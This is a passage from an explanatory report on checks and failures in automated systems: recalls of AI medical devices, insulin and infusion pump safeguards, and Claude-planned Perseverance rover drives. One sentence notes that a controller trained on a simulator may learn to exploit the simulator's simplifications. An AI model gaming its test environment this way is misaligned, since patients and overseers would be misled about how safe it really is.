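Recalls are firmer evidence than incident reports, because a company has acknowledged a problem and acted on it. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), a research letter in *JAMA Health Forum*, examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised up to November 2024. Sixty of them (6.3%) were linked to 182 recalls. MedTech Dive reports that the most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors, followed by delayed or lost function. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Reuters reports that this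 is about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules.

A single fault can count more than once in the total, because the letter distinguishes between recall-device pairs, FDA recall numbers and underlying problems. Recalls also depend on somebody noticing the fault. An early recall may mean that a device was poorly tested, or that its maker was monitoring it closely.

Tinglong Dai, the study's lead author, said that the "vast majority" of the recalled devices had not undergone clinical trials. According to Reuters, FDA rules do not require makers to test most AI devices on patients. Makers can instead compare them with earlier devices, including ones without AI. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls*, a study of 903 AI devices, likewise found more recalls among devices that lacked information on clinical studies.

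Neither study proves that trials would have prevented the recalls. Devices without trials may differ in other ways, such as how many hospitals use them. TechTarget's *Public companies linked to 92% of AI medical device recalls* shows how such a difference might arise, since large companies tend to sell to more hospitals and so have more users to find faults. The studies also cover AI devices of every kind, including many that analyse images and never guide an instrument. They are a reason to want better testing of AI in general, but they provide little evidence about how often a navigation system misplaces a tool.

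### Changing the AI in a cleared device

A manufacturer can retrain a learned model after the FDA has cleared it, and the new version may make different mistakes. A company ordinarily needs a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For AI, it can ask the FDA to authorise a *predetermined change control plan* in advance. The plan describes the intended changes, how the company will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. The company can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. The FDA finalised non-binding guidance on these plans at the end of 2024.

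The value of such a plan for a navigation system depends heavily on the test it specifies. Suppose a company retrains a model that labels the sinuses, and its average accuracy rises from 94% to 96%. The update could still be dangerous if the remaining errors now cluster around the carotid artery. A good plan would set a separate limit for errors near structures a surgeon must not touch. It would also require testing the whole system, including the displayed position of the instrument, because a hospital's own landmark checks may be too coarse to detect a change of a millimetre or two.

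Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA's main priorities for its 2027 fiscal year include finalising a January 2025 draft on how companies should manage AI devices over their lifetime. The agency also plans to finalise guidance on what companies should submit before marketing a surgical robot. Kelly (2026) reports in *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* that the FDA published the surgical robot draft in September 2026 and plans a two-day public workshop on evaluating robots that can act autonomously or at a distance. RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* reports that industry and patient groups want narrower cybersecurity requirements and answers to questions about animal tests and simulation.

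Regulation of generative AI is at an earlier stage. In August 2026 the FDA issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use it, with comments due by 19 October. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the paper sets no policy but suggests matching scrutiny to a device's clinical significance and autonomy. The paper also suggests monitoring both the product and its foundation model (the general-purpose model it is built on), since a supplier's update to that model could otherwise change a device without any decision by its maker. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the FDA expects to keep its existing risk-based approach and is asking how companies should modify such devices over time.

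The agency will have to apply these rules with fewer specialists. Current and former employees told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one FDA unit left or lost their jobs in early 2025. Members of that unit used to try to "break" the models in new devices and check whether their performance declined over time. Two former employees said some reviewers' workloads had nearly doubled. A spokesperson for the health department replied that the FDA applies the same rigorous standards to AI devices as to any other product and is still recruiting.

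## Insulin and infusion pumps: limits on doses set by software

An automated insulin delivery system changes a patient's dose every few minutes, even while the patient sleeps. Nobody approves each change, whereas a surgeon using a navigation system can stop and touch a landmark before cutting. Most of the protection for insulin users therefore has to come from limits and monitors built into the devices. Hospital infusion pumps use similar limits, but a nurse normally starts the infusion and can override many of the warnings.

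### How automated insulin delivery works

People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. If they go without it, their blood can become dangerously acidic within hours, a condition called ketoacidosis. Too much insulin can cause confusion, seizures and death. American devices display glucose in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), and most patients aim to keep theirs between 70 and 180. A value below 54 is seriously low.

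A sensor under the skin measures glucose every one to five minutes. Software on the pump or a phone, called the controller, uses the readings to set the insulin dose, which the pump delivers through a thin tube called a cannula. Patients need a steady background supply of insulin (*basal*) and larger doses (*boluses*) for meals and high readings. Tandem's Control-IQ+ controller predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead and adjusts insulin to match, according to Tandem Diabetes Care's *Tandem Mobi Now FDA Cleared*. In announcing the clearance of its MiniMed Fit pump in November, MiniMed (2026) said the system can give correction doses every five minutes.

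Isaacs (2026) notes in *Diabetes Dialogue* that users still have to tell these systems about meals and exercise. Food raises glucose faster than injected insulin lowers it, so a controller that responds only after glucose rises acts late. The user confirms a meal bolus on a screen, but the automatic adjustments go straight to the pump.

Companies are trying to build insulin pumps that don't need users to announce meals. Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, discusses a first trial of MiniMed's Vivera algorithm, in which 24 adults went through three phases of three weeks each. The early results suggest the algorithm may hold glucose in range without these announcements, but a trial of that size is very unlikely to reveal a rare fault.

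### Conventional and learned controllers

The main controllers on sale in 2026 are conventional control algorithms. Omnipod 5 uses model predictive control, meaning the software uses equations to forecast glucose under different doses and picks the dose with the best forecast. MiniMed's controller is derived from a standard industrial method that responds to the size of an error, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing. Several systems also adapt to the user, for example by updating an estimate of daily insulin needs. These updates change a few numbers in fixed equations, so their effect is much easier to bound than a neural network's output.

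Companies are developing insulin controllers shaped more heavily by data. Insulet, which makes the Omnipod, is testing one for type 2 diabetes in up to 350 adults and describes it as "trained on extensive real and simulated patient data". That description could fit either a neural network or a conventional controller tuned on data. The system needs neither meal announcements nor start-up settings, so people have two fewer chances to notice something odd. Insulet plans to apply for FDA clearance in 2027. Beta Bionics (2026) has already submitted its next dosing algorithm, 3D Intelligence. The FDA's rules on changes to AI devices would cover later retraining of any learned controller.

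### The dose formula

For a bolus, pumps use a formula that many patients also know by heart:

dose = carbohydrate ÷ ratio + (glucose − target) ÷ insulin sensitivity − active insulin

The carbohydrate ratio is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers. Insulin sensitivity is how much one unit lowers glucose. Active insulin is the insulin still working from earlier doses. Someone about to eat 60 g of carbohydrate, with a ratio of 10 g per unit, needs 6 units for the meal. If their glucose is 160 mg/dL, their target is 110 mg/dL and their insulin sensitivity is 50 mg/dL per unit, they need 1 more unit to reach the target. Subtracting 0.5 units of active insulin gives a dose of 6.5 units.

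No device measures active insulin in the body, so the software estimates it from the doses the pump has recorded. The estimate is wrong if the insulin never reached the body. In 2026 Insulet issued a correction covering about 7 million Omnipod pods, some of which had a small tear in the cannula that could let insulin leak onto the skin. A pump with a leak would still count the lost insulin as active and subtract it from the next dose. Insulet found the fault by monitoring products in use, and knew of 24 serious events.

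### A wrong dose of ordinary size

Suppose the sensor reads 200 mg/dL but the true value is 120. The patient is not eating and has no active insulin, the target is 110, and the insulin sensitivity is 50 mg/dL per unit. The formula gives (200 − 110) ÷ 50, or 1.8 units, when the right correction is 0.2 units. The 1.8 units will lower the patient's glucose by 1.8 × 50, or 90 mg/dL, to about 30 mg/dL, which is low enough to cause unconsciousness.

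A dose of 1.8 units is ordinary for an adult, so no sensible cap would block it. A cap of 1 unit would leave this patient's glucose at 70, but it would also undertreat everyone whose glucose really is 200. Under the formula, a full correction brings true glucose to the target minus the sensor's error, here 110 − 80 = 30. A different insulin sensitivity would change the dose but not the final glucose level.

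Some controllers automatically give only part of a correction. Control-IQ gives 60% of the calculated amount, at most once an hour. In this case that would be 1.08 units, and glucose would fall to 66 instead of 30. If the sensor kept reading 80 too high, the display would show 146. Partial doses leave more time for someone to notice the sensor error, but a controller that continued to steer the reading towards 110 would still push the true value towards 30.

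### Protections in the pump

A cap on active insulin limits repeated doses when a sensor is stuck at a high reading, but it does little about the first 1.8 units. Most systems also suspend insulin when they predict a low, but that prediction uses the same sensor. If the sensor read 80 mg/dL too high, the display could never fall below 80, so a suspension threshold of 70 would never trigger. This is a common-cause failure, because the same bad reading causes the overdose and disables the protection against it.

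The sensor's fault detection checks for signals that a body is unlikely to produce, such as a sudden jump, heavy noise or the sharp dip that occurs when someone sleeps on the sensor. It can miss a steady offset, because the shifted readings still look like real glucose levels.

If sensor readings stop, the pump typically returns to a preset background rate after about 20 minutes. This is a simple fallback controller, because a clinician chose the rate in advance and the pump needs no sensor to deliver it. The patient loses automatic corrections but keeps a basic supply of insulin.

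A fingerstick test is the most independent check on the glucose sensor. It measures glucose in a drop of blood instead of the fluid under the skin, and it has its own strip, meter and calibration. It can also be wrong, for example if there is sugar on the finger, but rarely in the same way as the sensor. However, it only helps if somebody suspects a problem and does the test.

| Protection | Sensor reads 80 mg/dL too high | Sensor reads 80 mg/dL too low |
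|---|---|---|
| Cap on one dose | Allows the 1.8 units | No help, since the dose is too small |
| Cap on active insulin | Limits later doses | No help |
| Suspension on predicted low | Never triggers | Triggers wrongly and withholds insulin |
| Sensor fault detection | Likely to miss a steady error | Likely to miss a steady error |
| Return to preset rate | Helps once the sensor is off | Helps once the sensor is off |
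| Fingerstick | Reveals the error | Reveals the error |

Software that handles missing readings can contain errors. In February 2025, Tandem warned users about version 7.9 of its pump software. FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) explains that after a gap in the sensor data, Control-IQ+ could misjudge the trend if the reading at either end of the gap was above 255 mg/dL, and then give too much or too little insulin. Tandem told users to turn off Control-IQ+, the main controller, and let the pump follow its programmed profile, which was still usable. The record covers 85 Mobi pumps. For a later defect, RegDataLab lists 122,958 Tandem pumps that could give an unexpected automatic correction when paired with a Dexcom G7 sensor.

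### Factory calibration and the accuracy rules

In a glucose sensor, an enzyme on a thin filament reacts with glucose and produces a small electric current, which software converts into a glucose reading in mg/dL. Older sensors needed fingersticks, often twice a day, to set that conversion. Makers of newer sensors test samples from each production batch in the laboratory and set the conversion at the factory.

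Factory calibration spares patients the chore of calibrating a glucose sensor by fingerstick and eliminates the mistakes they made while doing it. But a factory calibration error affects everyone who uses the batch, rather than one patient. A patient whose sensor needs no fingersticks also has fewer chances to notice when it is wrong.

In 2018 the FDA created a class of *integrated* sensors that can work with other companies' pumps and controllers, and set accuracy requirements for them. In a clinical study, the maker compares sensor readings with laboratory blood measurements and has to show with 95% confidence that agreement exceeds these levels:

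| Sensor reading | Close agreement | Loose agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | 85% within 15 mg/dL | 98% within 40 mg/dL |
| 70 to 180 mg/dL | 70% within 15% | 99% within 40% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | 80% within 15% | 99% within 40% |

More than 87% of all readings must also fall within 20% of the blood value. The study must contain no reading above 180 when the true value is below 70, and none below 70 when the true value is above 180.

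The reading of 200 in the worked case is 67% above the true value. The rules allow such readings only if they are very rare. The percentages also pool readings from many sensors, so a product could pass even if one sensor in 200 were always wrong by more than 40%, because only 0.5% of readings would be that far off. Among 3 million sensors, 15,000 would be faulty, and each could give its wearer wrong readings for up to two weeks.

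Separate FDA rules cover the other parts. The agency's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for the Tandem Mobi places it in the class of "alternate controller enabled" pumps, which accept commands from a compatible controller. Pump makers must show that their devices deliver doses accurately and communicate reliably, and controller makers must validate the dosing. Patients can then combine parts from different companies. But a sensor, pump and controller that each meet their own rules can still fail together, as the G7 defect suggests, so companies need to test the combinations.

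### Testing on simulated patients

Developers test a controller on simulated patients before they test it on people. The best-known simulator comes from the University of Virginia and the University of Padova. In 2008 the FDA accepted it as a substitute for animal tests of insulin controllers. The full version has 300 virtual patients, split equally among adults, adolescents and children.

Each virtual patient is a set of equations that describe how glucose from food enters the blood, how insulin moves there from under the skin, and how the liver and muscles respond. The simulator calculates the true glucose, and a model of the sensor adds delay and error. The controller receives only the sensor's value and sets a dose, which the simulator feeds back into the equations. The simulator repeats this cycle and covers days of simulated time in seconds. Engineers can introduce faults that would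 be unethical to test on a person, such as a sensor that reads 80 mg/dL too high all night, and count how many virtual patients end up with dangerously low glucose.

The simulator can only reproduce what its designers put in. Early versions kept a patient's insulin sensitivity constant through the day, which made glucose control easier than it is in real patients. Later versions added daily variation. Illness, stress, exercise, alcohol and a half-blocked cannula are hard to model well, and virtual patients forget to enter meals only if someone programs them to. Three hundred patients are also too few to find rare problems reliably. Even if they were a random sample of the population, a trait that affects one person in 1,000 would be absent from the group about three times in four.

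When a developer trains a controller on a simulator, the controller may learn to exploit the simulator's simplifications, and a test on the same simulator would not expose this. Testing on a different simulator helps, as does replaying recorded data from real patients, although a replay cannot show how glucose would have responded to a dose the patient never received.

### FreeStyle Libre 3: readings that were too low

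On 24 November 2025, Abbott (2025) announced a correction for about 3 million FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors in the United States, some of which could give falsely low readings. It traced the fault to one of several production lines. About half the sensors had expired or been used. By then Abbott had received reports of 736 severe events worldwide, 57 of them in the United States, and seven deaths, none in the United States. By 7 January 2026 the count of serious injuries had reached 860, according to FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*. The reports link these events to the fault but do not prove that it caused each one.

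A falsely low glucose reading can lead a person to eat unnecessary sugar or skip insulin they need. In an automated system, it can also trigger the protection against low glucose, which suspends insulin when the person needs it. Dose caps don't help here because they only prevent the pump from delivering too much insulin.

Abbott's checks on the production line had missed the fault, and the app and reader could not reveal it because they displayed what the sensor sent. Abbott says its internal testing found the problem. It advised people to use a blood glucose meter whenever the readings did not match their symptoms or expectations. This advice depends on the patient noticing a mismatch, and high glucose can build up for hours with few symptoms. FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitoring (CGM) Sensor Recall* describes a 2024 recall of other Libre 3 sensors for falsely high readings, the same direction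 of error as in the worked case.

### Omnipod 5: a missing decimal point

In 2023, a software error in the Omnipod 5 app for Android phones could make it ignore the decimal point if a user changed a bolus to less than one unit and typed the point first. According to FDA's *Insulet Corporation Recalls Omnipod 5 Android App due to a Software Error*, ".2" became 2 units and ".20" could become 20, which are 10 and 100 times the intended dose.

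With an insulin sensitivity of 50 mg/dL per unit, the extra 1.8 units would lower glucose by 90 mg/dL. Many people who take less than one unit are small children. Each unit may lower their glucose by 200 mg/dL or more, so even the smaller error could be very dangerous for them.

The user was the last check on the dose. The app showed the amount on a confirmation screen before delivery and showed it again during delivery, and Insulet's *Medical Device Correction* (2023) told users to check all of these screens. The screens were accurate, but people who have just typed a number tend to see the number they meant to type. A maximum-bolus setting might block a mistaken dose of 20 units, but it would rarely block one of 2 units.

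Users discovered and reported the fault. Insulet knew of two injuries. It released a corrected version on 7 December 2023, and from 20 December the app would not run without the update. Insulet's own handheld controllers ran a different version of the software and were unaffected.

A better check would have compared the typed value with the dose the calculator had just recommended. A tenfold change, from 0.3 to 3 units, is unusual enough to justify a warning even though 3 units is a common dose. In 2025 Insulet had to correct a related problem in the iPhone app. According to AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-2016-2025*, the app did not recognise a comma as a decimal separator. RecallCheck adds that 0.1 unit could become 1 unit and that the app had about 80,000 active users. Testing every way people write small numbers would probably have caught both faults with very little effort.

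### Tandem Mobi: checks that stopped the insulin

The Tandem Mobi pump alerts the user with a vibration motor. It regularly measures the current through this motor and reports "Malfunction 12" if the current is out of range. Some software versions reported this malfunction when the motor was fine. FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* explains that the pump then stopped delivering insulin and disconnected from the glucose sensor and the phone app. Tandem wrote to customers on 6 October 2025 and offered a software update. By early November it had reported four serious injuries and no deaths. Fierce Biotech's *Tandem Diabetes issues software device correction for insulin pump malfunction* reports that more than 17,700 pumps were affected.

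FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* for the t:slim X2, another Tandem pump, describes a similar chain of events, in which faulty speaker wiring could trigger a malfunction that stopped insulin delivery. Stopping a pump that cannot warn its user makes some sense, but it replaces one hazard with another. Pumps deliver only fast-acting insulin, so a patient with type 1 diabetes has little left in the body a few hours after delivery stops, whereas switching off a radiotherapy beam is safe.

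A separate Mobi recall in November 2026 involved far more injuries. Pumps can raise an alarm when they detect an occlusion, a blockage that keeps insulin from flowing, but certain Mobi pumps raised this alarm when nothing was blocked. Insulin then stayed off until the user acknowledged the alarm and restarted delivery, which a sleeping patient might not do for hours. Newsroom America (2026), relaying the FDA's announcement, reports 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths as of 28 October.

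In both cases the pump's self-check was prone to false alarms, and no second check confirmed the result before the insulin stopped. FDA's notice on Malfunction 12 does not explain how Tandem discovered the fault. Neither failure involved the dose calculation, and a trial that measured only how well the controller managed glucose could easily have missed them. When the self-check reports a vibration motor fault, a safer design might keep delivering insulin at the preset rate while the phone or speaker sounds the alarm. False occlusion alarms are harder to handle, because a pump that keeps pushing against a real blockage delivers nothing and may release the built-up insulin all at once when the line clears.

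### Drug libraries in hospital pumps

Hospital infusion pumps deliver heart drugs, sedatives, painkillers, insulin and many other drugs into a vein. A physician orders the dose, a nurse programs the pump, and the pump uses conventional arithmetic to convert the dose into a flow rate. "Smart" pumps differ from other infusion pumps by having a *drug library*, a list of permitted concentrations and dose limits that the hospital's pharmacists write. These pumps do not generally use learned models.

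For a drug dosed by body weight, the calculation is

rate (mL per hour) = dose (µg per kg per minute) × weight (kg) × 60 ÷ concentration (µg per mL).

A dose of 0.1 µg per kg per minute for a 70 kg patient, from a bag with 16 µg per mL, needs a rate of 26.25 mL per hour. If the pump's drug library has a soft limit of 0.5 µg per kg per minute and a hard limit of 2 for this drug, a nurse who types 1 instead of 0.1 will get a warning, and one who types 10 cannot start the infusion.

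The limits do not protect against a wrong weight. If somebody enters the patient's weight in pounds, 154, as though it were kilograms, the pump will run at 57.75 mL per hour and deliver 2.2 times the intended dose. The screen will still show a dose of 0.1, well within the limits. A bag mixed at twice the labelled strength produces a similar error.

The measured benefits of dose limits in pump software have been smaller than expected. In *A Controlled Trial of Smart Infusion Pumps to Improve Medication Safety in Critically Ill Patients*, Rothschild and colleagues (2005) turned the pumps' warnings on and off in alternating periods over 744 heart surgery admissions. They found 2.03 serious medication errors per 100 patient-pump-days with the warnings off and 2.41 with them on, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Preventable harm occurred 14 times with the warnings off and 11 times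 with them on, too few cases to show an effect either way.

This is partly because nurses bypassed the library in about a quarter of infusions, using a basic mode that required only a rate and did not apply the limits. Dose limits also cannot catch many other errors, such as a wrong patient, a missing order or a bag that should have been changed. Schnock and colleagues (2017) observed 1,164 infusions at ten American hospitals that used smart pumps, and found at least one error or departure from policy in 60% of them. The most common kinds were labelling faults and bypassing the pump or its library, and few of the errors were likely to cause harm.

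The trial is more than twenty years old, and pumps have improved since, but it is still useful because it compared having the warnings on with having them off. A pump's log is weaker evidence because it may show that a nurse typed 10, hit a hard limit and then typed 1, but not whether a colleague would have caught the error anyway.

### Orders sent straight from the patient record

Many hospitals now connect their pumps to the electronic patient record. The nurse scans the patient's wristband, the bag and the pump, and the record sends the drug, concentration, weight and rate to the pump. The pump compares these values with its library, and the nurse checks the screen and presses start. This removes most of the typing, and it makes the library hard to bypass because the order arrives with the drug already selected.

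A pump connected to the medical record can still receive a wrong order. If someone records a patient's weight in pounds instead of kilograms, the system copies the mistake to the pump, and a nurse who compares the two screens will find that they agree. Nurses who set the rate by hand sometimes noticed that an order made no sense, but the connected system gives them less reason to think about the number. Tubing mix-ups can also get past the system. If the nurse scans one channel of a pump but hangs the bag on the next, each drug runs at the rate meant for the other.

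Before-and-after comparisons at individual hospitals generally report fewer manual entries and greater use of the drug library. These results make it reasonable to expect fewer programming errors, but most of the comparisons are too small to show whether fewer patients are harmed. Hospitals also often retrain staff and revise the library at the same time.

### Tighter limits and ignored alerts

Hospital logs commonly show that nurses override most soft-limit alerts. An override may be appropriate, because a patient in shock may need a dose outside the usual range, and some drug libraries have limits that do not match the hospital's practice. But a nurse who has overridden many needless alerts may override the next one without reading it.

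The argument for tight limits is that an alert takes a few seconds to handle, while an overdose can kill. A wider limit is also certain to miss some errors that a tight one would give the nurse a chance to catch. The argument against tight limits is that nurses have limited attention, so each needless alert makes them less likely to heed the others. The following example, with invented numbers, covers 10,000 infusions, 50 of which have a dangerous dose.

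| | Tight soft limits | Wide soft limits |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous doses flagged | 45 | 35 |
| Correct doses flagged | 1,200 | 150 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 4% | 19% |
| Share of right alerts that nurses act on | 30% | 80% |
| Dangerous doses stopped | 13.5 | 28 |

The tight limits have higher sensitivity but stop half as many errors. They would stop more errors only if nurses acted on more than 62% of the correct alerts, since 0.62 × 45 is about 28. Which limits work better therefore depends on how people respond to alerts. This varies between wards, and a hospital has to measure it for itself. It could do so with a hazard test in a simulated ward.

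Hard limits avoid this problem, but they can be too tight. If one blocks a drug during an emergency, staff will switch to the basic mode, which has no limits, and they may keep using it afterwards. Hard limits work best for doses that no patient should receive, such as ten times the usual maximum.

Hospitals have no good reason to keep a soft alert that nurses nearly always override without harm. Pharmacists can review the logs drug by drug, widen the limits that trigger such alerts, and keep soft alerts for doses that are rare and risky. They should also review infusions run outside the pump's drug library, because a ward that never uses the library records no overrides and can look better in the logs than one that does.

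## Mars rover drives written by a language model

Engineers on Earth can't stop a rover on Mars in time to save it. A radio signal takes roughly 4 to 24 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where the planets are in their orbits (Buntz, 2026, *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars*), and a picture of a hazard takes just as long to come back. Engineers therefore send instructions for a whole drive in advance and see the result later. A mistake can leave a rover permanently unable to drive. The Spirit rover became stuck in soft soil in 2009, and NASA eventually gave up trying to free it.

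For 28 years, people planned Mars rover drives by studying images of the terrain and placing *waypoints*, fixed locations where the rover takes up new instructions, usually no more than 100 metres apart. On 8 and 10 December 2025, the Perseverance rover completed the first drives on another planet with waypoints chosen by generative AI. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California, which operates the rover, ran the demonstration using Anthropic's language model Claude, which can also interpret images.

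### From orbital images to driving commands

JPL's engineers first gave Claude data and lessons from years of driving the rover. Claude then analysed images from HiRISE, a camera on a Mars orbiter, and slope data from digital elevation models, which record the height of the ground. According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), Claude identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and generated a continuous path with waypoints.

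Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that Claude built the path from ten-metre segments, then criticised and revised its own waypoints. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a format developed for an earlier Mars rover mission.

The engineers tested the commands in simulation on a digital twin of the rover. They also reviewed the plans and made small changes before sending them to Mars. Perseverance drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 metres on the second, which took two and a half hours. Both were substantial drives but well short of the rover's longest in one Martian day, which JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025) gives as 411.7 metres, in June 2025.

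### What the simulation tested

The simulation covered more than 500,000 telemetry variables, the readings that a rover reports about its own state. JPL says its purpose was to make sure the commands were fully compatible with the rover's flight software. Anthropic says the simulation also checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards along the route. Such a simulation can reveal a command that the software would reject, or a path that ends somewhere the planners did not intend.

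However, the simulated terrain may not match the real terrain. If the map lacks a patch of soft sand, every variable may look normal even though the real rover would sink. The large number of variables does not help, because they all depend on the same terrain data. HiRISE's pixels are about 25 cm across, so a rock of that width may fill only one. Simulations of laboratory hardware, covered in the next section, have a similar weakness.

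### Sand ripples that the model had not seen

The engineers had photographs from the rover's own cameras, which Anthropic says Claude had not seen. At one narrow corridor, these ground-level images showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly. JPL's human planners, called rover drivers, decided to split that part of the route into shorter segments than Claude had.

JPL says that the AI used "the same imagery and data that human planners rely on". This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, since the drivers evidently also relied on ground-level images. JPL's statement may refer only to the orbital data.

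The photographs were an independent check because they came from a different camera with a different view, whereas Claude's critique of its own waypoints relied on the same model and the same orbital images. But the change at the corridor is only one correction, and it is unclear from either account whether the original waypoints would have endangered the rover. The correction also doesn't show how many other problems the drivers missed.

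This check works best near the start of a drive, where the rover's cameras have a good view. *Enabling Long & Precise Drives for The Perseverance Mars Rover* (Verma, Nash and colleagues, 2024) explains that planners mark hazards on orbital maps for long autonomous drives. The drivers therefore have less independent information about the far end of the route.

JPL could also give Claude the ground-level photographs. Claude's plans would probably improve, but the drivers would then be checking them against images it had already used.

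### Protection during the drive

Perseverance also has a runtime monitor, AutoNav, which uses conventional algorithms to map the nearby ground in 3D from camera images, identify hazards and choose a path between the waypoints. The rover has driven about 90% of its distance with AutoNav, according to Popular Science's *NASA's Perseverance Mars rover sets distance record*.

Planners can also draw "keep-in" and "keep-out" zones on the map. If the rover leaves the permitted area, it reports a fault and ends the drive. Other limits apply to tilt and slip. The rover detects slip by comparing how far its wheels have turned with how far the camera images show it has moved. Stopping is a good fallback here, because a parked rover is normally safe and loses only time.

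Strict limits stop the rover on ground it could cross safely. Verma (2026) reports in *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World* that the team raised the tilt limit to 24 degrees after thousands of simulations and reduced the required clearance under the rover's belly to 20 cm.

AutoNav is better at detecting rocks than soft ground because its cameras can measure a rock's shape, while loose sand may look as smooth as firm soil. The slip limit responds only after the wheels start to slip, so it works best if the rover can still back out.

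### What two successful drives can show

The December drives show that a language model can write a plan that a rover can follow after review and small changes. Two drives are too few to estimate reliably how often such plans would fail. If one plan in five led to a serious failure, both drives would still succeed 64% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% would take about 300 drives without a serious failure.

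The drives also tested more than Claude's waypoints, because the rover drivers had edited the plans and AutoNav could steer around obstacles. JPL's animation of the second drive shows several possible paths the rover was evaluating, and JPL's map shows the planned and actual routes as separate lines. Mediocre waypoints might have succeeded with the same help. JPL's account also includes no comparison with human plans for the same ground.

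According to Anthropic, the engineers estimate that using Claude this way will halve the time needed to plan a route. Anthropic sells the model, so it has an interest in the result, and JPL's announcement does not include the figure. The figure is also a forecast, and a fair measurement would include the time spent preparing the model's data and reviewing its plans. If reviewers saved time by looking less carefully at a plan because it seemed finished, the saving would come partly from automation bias.

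JPL could get better evidence without risking the rover by having Claude plan every drive in shadow mode for several months and comparing its routes with the human planners'. Engineers could also move a few waypoints into known sand ripples and count how many the reviewers noticed. Claude's involvement in driving is still experimental. In October 2026, Verma said the team was still exploring the use of generative AI to steer AutoNav.

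### How position errors grow

A safe route is only useful if the rover can locate itself on the map. Mars has no satellite positioning system, so Perseverance uses *visual odometry*. It takes pictures every metre or so and compares how rocks and other features shift between them to work out how far it has moved. Each estimate has a small error, and these errors add up as the rover drives.

Verma and colleagues explain that visual odometry could in principle keep the uncertainty to about 2% of the distance travelled. To be cautious, the team set the software to assume at least 5%, and 50% for any stretch where visual odometry fails. After one drive of 655.8 metres over three Martian days, the assumed uncertainty was 32.92 metres.

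The software expands every keep-out zone by the current uncertainty and shrinks every keep-in zone by the same amount. If the uncertainty is 5% of the distance driven, a 30-metre gap between two keep-out zones closes after 300 metres, when each zone has grown by 15 metres. The gap becomes too narrow for the rover somewhat earlier. On the third day of another drive, the uncertainty reached 26.91 metres, and the rover stopped after 14 metres because the enlarged zones left no way through.

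The assumed uncertainty can be much larger than the actual error. On 2 February 2026, after driving 159 metres, Perseverance had an assumed uncertainty of 8.4 metres. A comparison with the orbital map moved its estimated position by only 1.27 metres, or 0.8% of the distance driven. The wide margin protects the rover from unusually large errors, but it can block a safe path on an ordinary drive.

### Matching the rover's view to the map

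For most of the mission, people corrected the position error. After a drive, the rover sent a panorama to Earth, where specialists matched it to an orbital map and sent back the rover's location. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026) says this could take a day or more. A newer method lets the rover do the matching itself in about two minutes.

This is a registration problem like the ones in surgery, but with fewer unknowns. The rover finds its heading from the position of the Sun, so the software only has to find a shift in two directions. It works as follows:

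1. The rover takes a panorama, typically with five pairs of images, and the software converts it into a view from above.
2. For each pixel in that view, the software records whether it is brighter or darker than each of its eight neighbours. It does the same for the orbital map.
3. It tries different positions on the map and counts how many of these comparisons disagree. It also compares the heights of the ground.
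4. The position with the best combined score becomes the new estimate.

Comparing neighbouring pixels makes the method less sensitive to lighting and camera differences. If the whole orbital image is darker than the rover's, the brighter pixel in each pair is usually still brighter.

Verma and colleagues tested the method, a conventional algorithm, on 264 panoramas that specialists had already located. The average difference from the specialists' positions was 0.36 metres, and 99% of the results were within 0.93 metres. Other methods were often accurate too, but sometimes gave positions that were badly wrong. These errors are especially dangerous because a new position also resets the uncertainty to almost zero, so the keep-out zones shrink back to their original size even though the rover's estimated position is wrong.

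The matching runs on a commercial phone processor that Perseverance originally used to communicate with the Ingenuity helicopter. It is much faster than the rover's main computer but has little protection against radiation, which can flip bits in its memory. The software therefore runs the match at least twice. The main computer accepts the new position only if the results agree, the files are intact, the confidence scores are high enough and the correction is no larger than a set limit. This limit is similar to the soft limit on unusually large couch shifts in radiotherapy.

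*A Software-Based Approach to Radiation Mitigation for Planetary Missions* (Nash, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes software used on Mars that compared positions from two runs and accepted them only if they were identical. In January 2025, it rejected two positions that were 1 mm apart. The team traced such differences to damaged bits in the processor's memory. They blocked off the bad areas, but new ones kept appearing, so they changed the rule to accept differences of up to 10 cm. The looser limit is reasonable because 10 cm is less than half the width of a pixel on the orbital map.

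On 2 February 2026, the first run failed because an image file was corrupted. The next two runs agreed, and the rover adopted the new position estimate, which reduced the uncertainty in its location from 8.4 to 1.5 metres.

Running the same program twice can reveal random memory errors, but if two patches of ground looked alike, both runs would probably pick the same wrong one. The rover has to rely on the confidence scores and the limit on correction size to protect against that.

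### Mars Climate Orbiter: a check that nobody made

In 1999, NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter, a weather satellite, even though its engineers had data that could have revealed the fault. The navigation software was entirely conventional. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) explains how the error arose and why nobody corrected it.

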